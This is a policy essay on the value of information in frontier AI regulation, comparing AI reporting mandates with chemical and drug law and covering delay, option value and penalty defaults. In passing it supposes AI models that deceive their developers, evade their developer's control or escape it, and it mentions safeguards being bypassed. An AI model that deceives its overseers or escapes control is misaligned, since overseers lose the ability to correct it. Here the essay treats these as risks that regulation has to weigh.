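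Health agencies also make many decisions. NHS England (2022) expected NICE to look at 56 cancer treatments in the following year alone. An agency with that workload can check its past predictions to improve later ones, and can tolerate a few mistakes. Decisions about frontier AI are rare, and one mistake could do more harm than all the others combined. NICE also has trial data for most medicines, often with a comparison group, whereas estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest largely on judgement.

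To estimate the total value of more evidence about a drug, analysts multiply the value per patient by the number of patients. With an AI report, they would instead multiply by the number of later decisions it could inform. That number is small, and it shrinks quickly as new models replace the ones the report describes. But developers sell the same models in California, New York and Europe, so several governments could use one report.

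Health agencies' experience offers a rough check on optimistic assumptions about AI mandates. The hypothetical reporting regime described earlier was worth $2.6 billion if its reports always arrived and government always acted on them. If usable answers arrived only 37% of the time, the share of uncertainties fully resolved in the sample of cancer drugs, the regime would be worth $0.96 billion. If there were also only a 30% chance that government would respond, its value would fall to $0.29 billion, which would not cover a cost of $500 million. A sample of 12 drugs is a weak basis for predictions about AI, but NICE had a clearer question, better data and more control over the decision than any AI regulator has now.

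## Allowing for delay and irreversible harm

The $2.6 billion value of the hypothetical reporting regime assumes that the strict rule takes effect before the new models do any harm. Suppose instead that half the loss has already happened by then, as it could with the earlier example of a model in use for two years that takes officials one year to regulate. The rule can then prevent only $30 billion of the $60 billion loss, but it still costs $10 billion. With *s* for the share of the loss that comes too early to prevent, the earlier formula becomes:

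EVSI = p × d × ((1 − s) × L − C) − (1 − p) × f × C, or zero if this is negative

| Share of the loss before the rule takes effect | Value if government always acts | Value with a 30% response probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.6 billion | $0.78 billion |
| 25% | $1.55 billion | $0.47 billion |
| 50% | $0.5 billion | $0.15 billion |
| 62% or more | $0 | $0 |

If delay makes half the preventable harm unavoidable, the value falls by about four-fifths, because a true alarm saves $20 billion instead of $50 billion while a false one still costs $10 billion. Reducing delay can therefore add more value than increasing the political will to respond. Starting from $0.15 billion, doubling the response probability to 60% would raise the value to $0.3 billion, while halving the share of harm that occurs too early to prevent would raise it to $0.47 billion.

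These figures assume that developers pay the whole $10 billion as soon as the rule applies, for example to redesign their systems. If the cost builds up evenly over time, a rule that applies for half as long costs half as much, and the regime is worth $1.3 billion rather than $0.5 billion before allowing for the response probability.

### How long governments take to act

California's experts reported in June 2025, and SB 53 took effect about six months later, in January 2026. This was quick because a suitable bill was already before the legislature and its duties were light. Illinois left 18 months between passing its audit law and starting the audit requirement.

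Developers work to a shorter timetable. In June 2026, OpenAI confirmed its limited release of GPT-5.6 17 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it doubles in the time California took and grows eightfold in the time Illinois is taking. Evidence about the largest model at the start of such a process may be of little use in judging the largest one at the end.

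The federal government was able to force Anthropic's models offline in about a day because it already had the power to do so. Reporting deadlines make much less difference than existing authority to act. Replacing California's 15-day limit for incident reports with New York's 72 hours would save 12 days, which helps an official who can act immediately but hardly matters to a legislature that needs six months.

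### Quasi-option value

In the analysis so far, delay has only reduced the value of information. But if a decision can't be undone, postponing it can be worthwhile because more will be known later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty can justify some restriction of an activity that damages the environment. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Their standard example is wild land that a government can develop now or later but can't restore.

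The extra value of keeping the choice open is the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of learning conditional on postponement:

Quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, which nobody could recall once people had downloaded them. Publication would bring the public $1 billion of benefits in the first year and $7 billion afterwards. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it would do $60 billion of harm after the first year. Publishing now is worth $8 billion minus an expected $6 billion of harm, or $2 billion. Waiting a year without learning anything, then publishing, is worth $1 billion. If the government could learn during that year whether the model was dangerous, it would allow publication only if the model was safe,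 and waiting would be worth 90% of $7 billion, or $6.3 billion.

The table also shows what happens if the first-year benefits are $6 billion.

| | First-year benefits of $1 billion | First-year benefits of $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
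| Quasi-option value | $5.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Value of information | $4.3 billion | $0 |

The last two rows differ because quasi-option value assumes that the government waits. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) established that the two quantities are distinct. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) describes option value as a conditional value of information and shows that it is never smaller than the ordinary value. When first-year benefits are $6 billion, the government should allow publication immediately, so what it might have learned by waiting has no value for the decision. It would therefore be wrong to quote the $5.3 billion as the benefit of an information mandate, because the country would never receive it.

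With the 70% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate used earlier, the quasi-option value falls to about $3.1 billion. The value of information falls to about $2.1 billion when first-year benefits are $1 billion.

Fisher and Hanemann also work through a partly realistic example about whether to develop a remote part of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. They put the expected future benefits of development at $3.1 billion and of preservation at less than $0.8 billion. But research might turn the wild plant into a valuable crop, which gives preservation an option value of $328 million. They conclude that development should begin only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

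The case for delay depends on the research being able to settle the question. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that there is nothing to gain from waiting if the ignorance can't be resolved. The case also depends on the harm being irreversible. If the developer in the example kept the weights on its own computers, the government could allow use immediately, collect the first-year benefits, and, if the model proved dangerous, withdraw it before the harm began.

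### When irreversibility favours waiting to regulate

Regulation is also hard to undo, which is a reason to learn before regulating. Developers can't recover money they have spent on complying with a rule. The rule can also become hard to repeal, because companies that have paid to comply may want their rivals to pay too, and auditors may come to depend on the work.

The two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on the hypothetical regulator's decision. Suppose the reports arrive halfway through the period in which the harm would occur, and the 10% prior, the $10 billion rule and the reporting regime's accuracy are unchanged. The table gives the loss above which the regulator should impose the rule immediately.

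| What cannot be undone | Threshold if no reports are coming | Threshold if reports are coming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: harm stops when the rule starts, and costs stop when it ends | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| The cost: developers pay the full $10 billion as soon as the rule applies | $100 billion | $129 billion |
| The harm: use during the first half makes all the later harm unavoidable | $100 billion | $68 billion |

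The prospect of reports makes the regulator more willing to wait when compliance costs can't be recovered, because it might avoid spending $10 billion on a harmless technology. But if the harm would be irreversible, that prospect makes it more willing to restrict, because it can lift the restriction later if the reports are reassuring. Deaths in a catastrophe and the theft of a model's weights are both irreversible.

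When both the harm and the costs can be stopped, expecting reports later doesn't affect today's decision. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, draws the same conclusion about greenhouse gases, finding that the prospect of learning matters to current policy only if current policy changes the marginal costs or damages that later decision-makers will face. In that case, the prospect of learning can justify either stricter or looser policy.

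Climate economists have studied this question because politicians often cite the need for better science as a reason to postpone emission cuts. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the conflict between avoiding permanent environmental damage and avoiding investment in pollution controls that turn out to be unnecessary. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the standard mathematical conditions for deciding whether expected learning should make current policy stricter or looser. In their numerical model, expected learning usually reduced the best level of current emission cuts.

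Other papers support early action. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that scientific progress can justify earlier prevention if, roughly, people's desire to save for an uncertain future is strong enough compared with their dislike of risk. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the case for delaying irreversible steps holds more widely than critics think, and that the clear exceptions are probably rare in practice. The case for delay is strongest when the choice is all or nothing, as with publishing a model's weights.

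The case for waiting also depends on how quickly officials learn compared with how quickly harm occurs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points favour early action. In AI, a slow rise in ordinary fraud would resemble the first situation, since officials could collect a year of reports and still prevent most of the harm, whereas a model that escaped its developer's control would resemble the second. Analysts should therefore estimate the value of waiting separately for each danger.

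### When the evidence comes only from use

The argument for postponement depends on the assumption that information arrives whether or not the risky activity goes ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where only the activity produces the evidence. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site contains oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but how much depends on how quickly the evidence accumulates, and a few wells may be enough without developing the whole coast.

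Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Before release, testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but they can't observe how millions of customers will use it. An incident-reporting mandate produces mostly dependent evidence, since incidents happen only when somebody uses a model. A ban on release would cut off most of that evidence, while unrestricted release would expose far more people to risk than is necessary to collect it.

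Limited release lies between the two. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that gradual adoption is best for society when society can learn about a technology's risks over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that knows less than the company it regulates. The company is more willing than society to take risks, and neither the company nor the regulator can reverse the technology's spread. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Under the paper's assumptions, it is also the only policy achieving that result that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

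Reports would help to set the next cap in such a system. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also say that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal.

### Safeguards while the evidence comes in

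An interim safeguard limits harm during the wait without settling the larger question. It might restrict a model to vetted users, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-5.6, or require stronger protection for weights. In the example where half the loss comes before the rule, the expected harm during the wait is 10% of $30 billion, or $3 billion. A safeguard that prevented half of that harm would save $1.5 billion by reducing risk directly, ten times what the reports are worth at a 30% response probability. The safeguard should be easy to lift, because a costly one that became permanent would amount to the strict rule.

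Gan considers a more ambitious version, in which a regulator promises to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to development. It must make these promises before it knows how much protection safety research will provide. Under one policy, a company puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. Because computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late could follow its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety.

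In Gan's scenario, a policy of this kind leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other inputs are also judgements rather than measurements. No policy could satisfy both promises unless safety research were at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as assumed, customers could lose as little as 4.1% under a policy of this type. Evidence about how well safety research works could therefore be valuable even to a government that has already decided to restrict development, because it would show how long the restriction needs to last.

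### Conditional rules and emergency powers

A legislature can also shorten the delay by passing a conditional rule in advance. Such a law takes effect only on a defined finding, such as independent testers confirming that a model gives attackers much more help than any model already on sale. Suppose this reduces the share of the loss that comes too early to prevent from 50% to 10%, and the legislature needs no further vote. The reports are then worth about $2.2 billion instead of $0.15 billion.

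Legislators may choose the wrong trigger for an automatic rule. The training-cost threshold in SB 1047, for example, was out of date within months. If the chosen finding detected only 15% of real hazards, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, the automatic rule would lose about $0.24 billion on average, while officials who were free to ignore the alarms would lose nothing.

A poor trigger does harm, but so does having none. On these figures, the conditional rule is better if the trigger has more than about an 11% chance of working as intended. That favours trying a conditional rule, although a legislature with only a 30% chance of acting on an alarm may not agree to bind itself beforehand either. It may be more willing to do so before anyone knows which company the rule will affect.

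Legislators can also limit the damage from a bad trigger. They could let an agency update the technical test, require a quick check before any restriction begins, and make the restriction expire unless officials renew it. If a check allowed another 5% of the loss to occur but eliminated half the false alarms, it would raise the value of the reports from $2.2 billion to $2.4 billion. The law should also let officials act on dangers that the trigger misses. Otherwise, they may treat a model that hasn't met the trigger as proven safe.

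Standing emergency powers are more flexible because officials don't have to predict the exact danger. They suit Winter and Bullock's aim of keeping options open, although the two also worried about misuse. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, which suggests that a mistaken emergency order can be reversible, but users lost access in the meantime and the company had no public standard to meet. A short time limit, published criteria and a prompt review would reduce these problems. The kill switches that California is considering could stop a company from running a model on its own computers, but they couldn't retrieve weights that other people had already copied. To prevent that danger, officials need both the power to act and the evidence for using it before the model is released.

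## Choosing a legal duty that produces the missing information

Some of the most useful evidence about a model does not exist until somebody tests the model, and the developer is usually best placed to do so. An information-forcing rule gives the party in that position a reason to produce or reveal what officials need to know. Legal scholars developed the idea for contract law and then applied it to pollution and toxic chemicals. Governments have regulated chemicals in several ways for long enough to compare how much information each kind of duty produced, and of what kind.

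### Why companies know too little about their own hazards

In a 1989 article on toxic chemicals, the legal scholar Mary Lyndon gave three reasons why manufacturers seldom study the long-term safety of their products. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, summarises them and also applies them to polluters. First, safety tests are expensive and rarely conclusive. Second, buyers cannot check a company's safety claims, so good results do little for sales. Third, bad results count for more than good ones. A study that finds no cancer in rats leaves many other possible harms untested, while a study that finds cancer damages the product's reputation even if nobody knows whether the result applies to people. A company that documents a hazard may also attract lawsuits and stricter regulation.

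Wagner regards this ignorance as a burden that companies impose on everyone else, much like their pollution. On that view, companies should pay for the research, because nobody would need it if they were not creating the risk.

AI developers have somewhat different incentives. A solvent maker gains nothing by learning that its solvent causes cancer, but an AI developer wants to know how well its model finds software flaws, because customers will pay for that ability. Developers are more likely to neglect questions whose answers no customer would pay for, such as how much an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Most victims of such an attack would not be the developer's customers.

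### Penalty defaults

Much of contract law consists of default rules, which apply only when the parties have not agreed on something else. Courts usually choose the term that most parties would want. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that a court can sometimes do better by choosing a term that the better-informed party dislikes. To negotiate a different term, that party then has to reveal what it knows. Ayres and Gertner called such a term a penalty default.

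Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill's crankshaft had broken, and a carrier was late delivering it to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The miller sued for the profits he lost while the mill stood idle. The court ruled that the carrier did not owe them unless it had known about the special circumstances. After this ruling, a customer with an unusually large amount at stake had to tell the carrier about it to recover such losses, and the carrier could then charge more or take more care. Under the opposite rule, the customer could have kept quiet and left the carrier with a risk it didn't know about.

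*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) extends the idea to regulation. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh rule that a company can escape by getting an acceptable alternative approved. To get approval, the company has to disclose what it knows. If nobody has the necessary information yet, the company has a reason to produce it.

Karkkainen's leading example is Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986. Businesses must give a "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone they expose to a listed chemical that causes cancer or reproductive harm. They face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue. A business need not give a warning if it can prove that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for cancer means no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. Few polluters could make that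 calculation, let alone defend it in court, so businesses wanted the state to publish safe exposure levels and had a reason to help. Under ordinary regulation, by contrast, companies benefit when an agency lacks the data to set a standard.

Under Proposition 65, California set levels for 282 chemicals in less than five years, according to David Roe, who helped to write the law. That count does not show how much new information companies produced. Applegate and Baer (2006), in *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap*, think the law's main effect was to let the state set standards with less information. If they are right, Proposition 65 is a better example of faster regulation than of learning.

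A penalty default also needs a penalty that companies take seriously. The Endangered Species Act bans most activities that harm a listed animal's habitat, but since 1982 landowners have been able to get a permit by submitting a conservation plan. For years few applied, because the plans were expensive and the government seldom enforced the ban. In the 1990s the Interior Department threatened to halt development across much of southern California to protect a songbird. Landowners there began to negotiate, and by September 2001 the department had agreed to more than 360 plans nationwide, covering 30 million acres. Each plan required detailed data on the land and its wildlife. California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaching SB 53 would not put similar pressure on a large AI developer.

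### Three duties and the cost of ignorance

Laws that require companies to provide information fall into three broad types, which differ most in what happens when nobody knows whether a product is dangerous.

| Duty | What the company must do | Who bears the cost if nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclose what you know** | Hand over existing information | The public, because a company that has not looked has nothing to disclose |
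| **Test and report** | Run specified tests and submit the results | The company pays for the tests, and the public bears any risk that they miss or that arises before the results |
| **Prove safety before sale** | Satisfy an official that the product is safe enough | The company, which cannot sell, and customers who would have benefited from a safe product |

A testing duty has another weakness if an agency must justify each test before ordering it. The public then remains exposed to risks that a test might reveal until the agency has enough evidence to order one, as happened with chemicals in the United States for 40 years.

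### What the duties produced for chemicals and drugs

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, it declared that manufacturers should be responsible for producing data on their chemicals. But EPA could order tests only by writing a formal regulation. According to Bergeson, Campbell and Hutton's *TSCA—Chemical Testing Issues*, EPA first had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made large quantities of it and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. Applegate and Baer call this a Catch-22, because EPA already needed information about a chemical to justify ordering tests on it.

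In 1988 a federal appeals court set an achievable standard for EPA to order tests, requiring a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting harmful exposure. But the procedure was slow. EPA proposed four major testing regulations between 1991 and 2000 and had completed only one by early 2005. That one took five years, and the number of chemicals it covered fell from 47 to 34.

By then, EPA had issued testing regulations for about 120 chemicals and reached agreements with manufacturers on about 60 more, according to Bergeson and colleagues. Together these covered roughly 0.3% of the approximately 62,000 chemicals already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. In 1998, EPA found that 43% of the chemicals Americans used in the largest quantities had no publicly available data on basic toxicity, and only 7% had a full set of basic data. Over 33 years, EPA banned or restricted only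 five existing chemicals under the act (Adelman 2010, *A Cautiously Pessimistic Appraisal of Trends in Toxics Regulation*).

Since Congress amended the act in 2016, EPA has been able to require tests by order, which is quicker than writing a regulation. EPA also no longer has to show a possible risk in every case. Its *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* explains that the agency can order tests when it needs the results to review a new chemical or to complete a risk evaluation of an existing one.

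A legal power to demand information is of limited use to an agency without the staff to exercise it. EPA did not issue its first test order until 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Three Lawsuits Aim to Shape EPA's Use of Chemical Test Orders* (2022). The order was for a pigment called Violet 29. JD Supra's *EPA Issues TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* reports that the new data, together with information the manufacturer volunteered, led EPA to change how it analysed exposure and health effects. Orders for nine chemicals followed in January 2021, and a second round in March 2022 covered eight. By that summer EPA faced lawsuits, some claiming that it had not justified the tests and others that it was ordering too few. The agency calls the orders "complex and resource-intensive" to prepare, and GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that it had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals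 since 2016, partly because of poor workforce planning.

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since June 2007, instead requires a company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year to register it with data on its hazards or stop selling it. Larger quantities require more data. Some of the tests that EPA ordered in 2021 were already common requirements in Europe for chemicals sold in large volumes, according to Chemical Processing's *TSA Chemical Review*. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in May 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

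That figure is not directly comparable with the number of tests EPA has ordered, because a company can register a chemical using old studies or data on similar chemicals. Writing in 2010, before most of the registration deadlines, Adelman doubted that REACH would change much in practice, since companies could exploit its tiers and its tolerance of alternative methods. But a difference this large is hard to explain by weak registrations alone. In Europe, a company that does nothing loses its market, while in the United States it could keep selling until EPA built a case for testing.

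Drug approval is the strongest form of the third duty. A company must persuade regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so it pays for years of trials it might otherwise avoid. Applegate and Baer cite a 1984 National Academy of Sciences study, which showed that licensing systems for drugs and pesticides produced far more data than rules that applied only after products were on sale. Older products often escaped these requirements. In the same study, 38% of pesticides had no toxicity data, and Wagner notes that the gaps were greatest for those already in use when the rules became stricter.

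Evidence of safety is expensive and incomplete. Wagner cites an estimate from the early 1990s that testing a single drug cost $231 million, and a later study that found serious or life-threatening effects, unknown or undisclosed at approval, in about a fifth of new drugs within 25 years. Regulators therefore need reports of harm from actual use even after safety has been proved. Applegate and Baer warn that reviewing products before approval and monitoring them afterward can compete for money. When drug companies began paying fees to speed up approvals, the US Food and Drug Administration had to maintain its own spending on reviews, and monitoring of drugs already on sale suffered.

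### Where AI laws fit

Most duties in current AI law are of the first type. They require developers to disclose what they know and keep their promises, but specify few tests.

| AI duty | Closest type | If the developer has not looked |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety framework** (California, New York) | Disclose | It must describe its methods, but can choose undemanding ones |
| **Follow the framework** (California, New York) | Test and report, to the developer's own standard | It breaks the law only if it promised to look |
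| **Report critical safety incidents** (California, New York) | Disclose | It has nothing to report |
| **Submit summaries of internal-use risk assessments** (California, New York) | Disclose | It has little to summarise |
| **Run state-of-the-art evaluations** (EU code) | Test and report | It breaks its commitment under the code |
| **Proceed only if systemic risks are acceptable** (EU code) | Prove safety, with the developer as first judge | It should not proceed |
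| **Federal controls on releases in 2026** | Prove safety, without a public standard | Officials may restrict the model anyway |

The gap is clearest in the duty to report a model that deceives its own developer. Such a report is potentially the most useful warning because it can come before anyone is hurt. But a developer has to monitor its models closely to detect deception, so a careless company could file fewer reports than a careful one, and an official could mistake its poor monitoring for safety.

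Unlike TSCA, SB 53 and the RAISE Act still give government published frameworks that show which tests each company considers necessary. Officials can compare these frameworks across companies. If every leading developer but one tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks, a legislature has a reason to make that test compulsory. The disclosure duty would then have helped the legislature design a testing duty, although it would not have produced the one developer's missing result.

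### A penalty default for AI models

Suppose a law required developers to restrict each new frontier model to vetted users and protect its weights against theft, unless they could show that it gave attackers no more help than models already on sale. This safeguard is the strict rule from the earlier example, which costs $10 billion and prevents a $60 billion loss if the hazard is real. There is a 10% chance that the hazard is real. The developer's test is as reliable as the earlier reports, so 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones fail it.

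If government responds perfectly to the results, the penalty default has the same expected cost as a reporting regime, $3.4 billion. If government fails to respond, the model stays unrestricted under a reporting regime, whereas the safeguard stays in place under a penalty default.

| Approach | Expected cost if government always acts on the result | Expected cost if it acts 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
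| No rule and no reports | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Reporting: impose the safeguard after an alarm | $3.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Penalty default: lift the safeguard after a pass | $3.4 billion | $8.0 billion |

A penalty default run by a slow agency would be worse than no rule, because it would leave most harmless models under an expensive restriction. On these figures, the law would do more good than harm only if the agency lifted the safeguard for at least 61% of the models that pass.

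Legislators can avoid this problem by having the safeguard end automatically, for example 30 days after a model passes its tests, unless the agency objects with reasons. The expected cost would then be close to $3.4 billion even if officials did nothing. The evidence would also arrive before general release. If half the harm comes too early to prevent and government acts on 30% of alarms, a reporting regime is worth only $0.15 billion. The automatic penalty default would be worth $2.6 billion, before subtracting the cost of the tests and of any delay to harmless models.

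Developers would have a strong reason to test. If passing would spare a company its expected $1 billion share of the safeguard's cost, a harmless model's 90% chance of passing would be worth $900 million to the company, and a dangerous model's 30% chance would be worth $300 million. Companies would therefore probably test both kinds of model, so officials would learn from the test result but not from a company's decision to test.

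They would learn much less if the company could repeat the test until its model passed. With three independent attempts, about 66% of dangerous models would pass at least once, and the value of the test would fall from $2.6 billion to $1.7 billion. With ten attempts, the test would be worth about $0.14 billion. Applegate and Baer suggest a remedy for chemicals that would work here too. Companies would have to register each study when it begins, so that they could not submit only the favourable ones.

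Showing that a capability is absent is also harder than showing that it is present. One success proves that a model can carry out an attack, but testers need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. That result applies only to the tasks and prompting methods they used. Somebody may find a better method after release, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable's safeguards. A sensible law would therefore have independent testers try the model with its safeguards removed, and would let the agency restore the restriction if new evidence appeared.

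If the possible loss were $1 trillion, passing this test should not exempt a developer from the safeguard, just as the absence of an alarm did not justify skipping the rule in the earlier example. The law would need to use a much more sensitive test or require the safeguard regardless of the result.

A company can also comply without teaching the government anything, by accepting the safeguard or removing the dangerous ability from the model. Karkkainen describes a similar result under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to write a long impact statement for any project that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies often avoid the statement by redesigning the project to do less damage. That may be good for the environment, but the public learns less than it would from a full statement. A penalty default for AI could likewise succeed mainly by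 reducing risk directly.

Penalty defaults can also seem unfair. Some Californian landowners thought the negotiations over habitat looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the two can be hard to distinguish. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 worked somewhat like a penalty default, since officials imposed a harsh restriction and lifted it after a review. But they had not published a test that the company could meet to get the restriction lifted. A statute that stated the test in advance would be fairer, and developers would know which evidence to produce. Such a statute may be difficult to enact, since attempts to copy Proposition 65 failed in five other states, including New York and Illinois.

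### Can anyone produce or check the information?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford raised a more basic objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). They argued that a disclosure law may require information that nobody can yet produce. Under federal guidelines, for example, developers of government algorithms should outline a project's potential impacts, which they may be unable to predict. Other proposals would require an explanation of how a model reached a particular answer, although researchers disagree about how to produce such explanations or judge their quality. Explaining every answer could also be prohibitively expensive for a system that gives millions a day.

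They also doubt that agencies could use the information. Officials need to understand AI systems to know what to ask for, and checking the answers takes far more expertise and money than collecting them. Companies may also refuse to hand over details that they regard as trade secrets. Guha and colleagues point out that disclosure works well in financial markets partly because shareholders can sue over false statements and professional analysts interpret the documents, and there are few equivalents for AI.

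The same essay gives part of the reply, which is that disclosure demands less of an agency than other forms of regulation. The company has to collect the information, and officials can ask for whatever is relevant without writing detailed technical standards. Guha and colleagues recommend that government gather information about emerging risks, for instance through adverse event reports. Such reports describe past events, so they do not depend on anyone's ability to predict. Two co-authors, Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later helped lead the California report that recommended evidence-generating policy.

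The objection also applies to some questions more than others. Developers may be unable to explain why a model gave an answer, but they can measure how often it completes a set of hacking tasks. The companies that signed the EU code have committed to run tests like these and share the results. Officials can check some of the results by reading the sample inputs and outputs that the code requires or by rerunning a few tests chosen at random. They still need staff who can do this, and EPA's experience suggests that legislators should fund those staff when they create the duty.

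Wagner chooses between the remaining options by asking whether regulators can specify a test precisely enough that a company cannot manipulate it. If they can, they should require the test. If they can't because the company knows so much more than they do, they should assume the worst and let the company provide credible evidence to the contrary. By this rule, regulators should require AI developers to compare their models with existing ones on a fixed set of hacking tasks, at least until the tasks become outdated. But they may need to assume that a model would evade its developer's control unless the developer provides credible evidence that it would not.

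However, a penalty default can't produce information that nobody has a way to obtain. If no test could show that a model was safe, a rule restricting it until somebody proved its safety would in practice be a ban. That could be justified for a danger as large and irreversible as a model escaping human control. For a smaller or reversible harm, it would penalize developers and their customers for uncertainty they couldn't reduce, and a duty to report incidents would be better.

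## Anticipating how developers will respond

Developers choose what to test, what to write down and what to call an incident, and they know that customers, rivals and officials may react to what they report. The calculations so far leave this out, because they assume a report would be the same whoever was going to read it. Good's theorem about free information doesn't cover reports that developers can shape in this way, and a badly designed mandate can leave government with less evidence than it would have had without one.

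### Why silence ought to reveal bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that companies might disclose even bad news when no law requires it. Suppose five developers sell models whose chances of causing serious harm are 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it. If all five keep quiet, customers assume the average, 10%, so the developers at 0% and 5% gain by publishing. The average among the other three is then 15%, so the developer at 10% publishes too, and then the developer at 15% does the same. Customers can then infer that the only developer still silent is the one at 20%.

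This process is called unravelling. If it worked for AI, nobody would need a law to extract what developers already know. It requires several conditions:

- Each company knows its own risk, and customers know that it does.
- The company can prove its figure cheaply.
- Publishing has no other cost, such as helping rivals or attackers.
- Customers notice silence and treat it as bad news.
- Customers care enough about the risk to pay less for a dangerous product.

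AI meets few of the conditions for unravelling. Many victims of a cyberattack would not be the developer's customers, and publishing some test results would help attackers. Unravelling is incomplete even in simpler markets. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports that when nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthy food use them and makers of unhealthy food often don't. It warns that AI developers can similarly choose which benchmark results to publish.

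The first condition matters most for information mandates. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that unravelling stops if some companies don't know their own risk. A company with a bad result can then keep quiet, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that never ran the test.

### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Suppose 100 developers each have a new model, and ten of the models are dangerous. Half the developers can run a perfectly accurate test for $20 million. The other half lack the expertise to run it at any price. A model earns $1 billion if customers know it is safe and nothing if they know it is dangerous. If customers are unsure, earnings fall in proportion to the risk, so an untested model with a 10% chance of being dangerous earns $900 million.

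Suppose the law now requires developers to disclose any test result they have, and the state can catch those who don't. A developer that discloses no result therefore has not tested, and its model earns $900 million. A developer that tests has a 90% chance of earning $1 billion and a 10% chance of earning nothing, which also averages $900 million. Testing costs $20 million and doesn't raise average earnings, so no developer tests.

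Without the law, a developer can hide a bad result. If all 50 capable developers test their models, 45 publish good results. The 55 models without published results include all ten dangerous ones, so customers put the chance that any one of them is dangerous at 18.2%, and its developer earns $818 million. A capable developer that tests has a 90% chance of earning $1 billion and a 10% chance of earning $818 million, or $982 million on average. That is $164 million more than it would earn by not testing, so it pays for the test.

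The earlier regulator would impose its $10 billion rule on any model with more than a 16.7% chance of causing $60 billion of harm. If it makes that choice for each model separately, the evidence is worth:

| Legal duty | What developers do | What the regulator does | Value of the information, per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 45 publish good results | Restricts the 55 silent models | $0.5 billion |
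| **Disclose known results** | Nobody tests | Restricts none | $0 |
| **Test if able, and disclose** | 50 test, and five find danger | Restricts those five | $2.5 billion |

The duty to disclose would eliminate the $0.5 billion of value that voluntary disclosure provided, but an analyst who assumed that developers would keep testing as before would estimate the duty's value at $2.5 billion.

Matthews and Postlewaite examined in 1985 how a duty to disclose test results affects testing when tests cost nothing. In 1994 Shavell observed that companies have more reason to acquire information when they don't have to disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell then proved that the public can be better off without the duty, because companies test more and more favorable results become public, although in other cases the duty is better. They could not find a simple rule for telling the cases apart.

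In their model, the duty weakens the incentive to test without removing it, because a company that learns the truth can set a better price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth half as much to the company as to society. My example leads to no testing at all because I assumed that earnings fall in exact proportion to risk.

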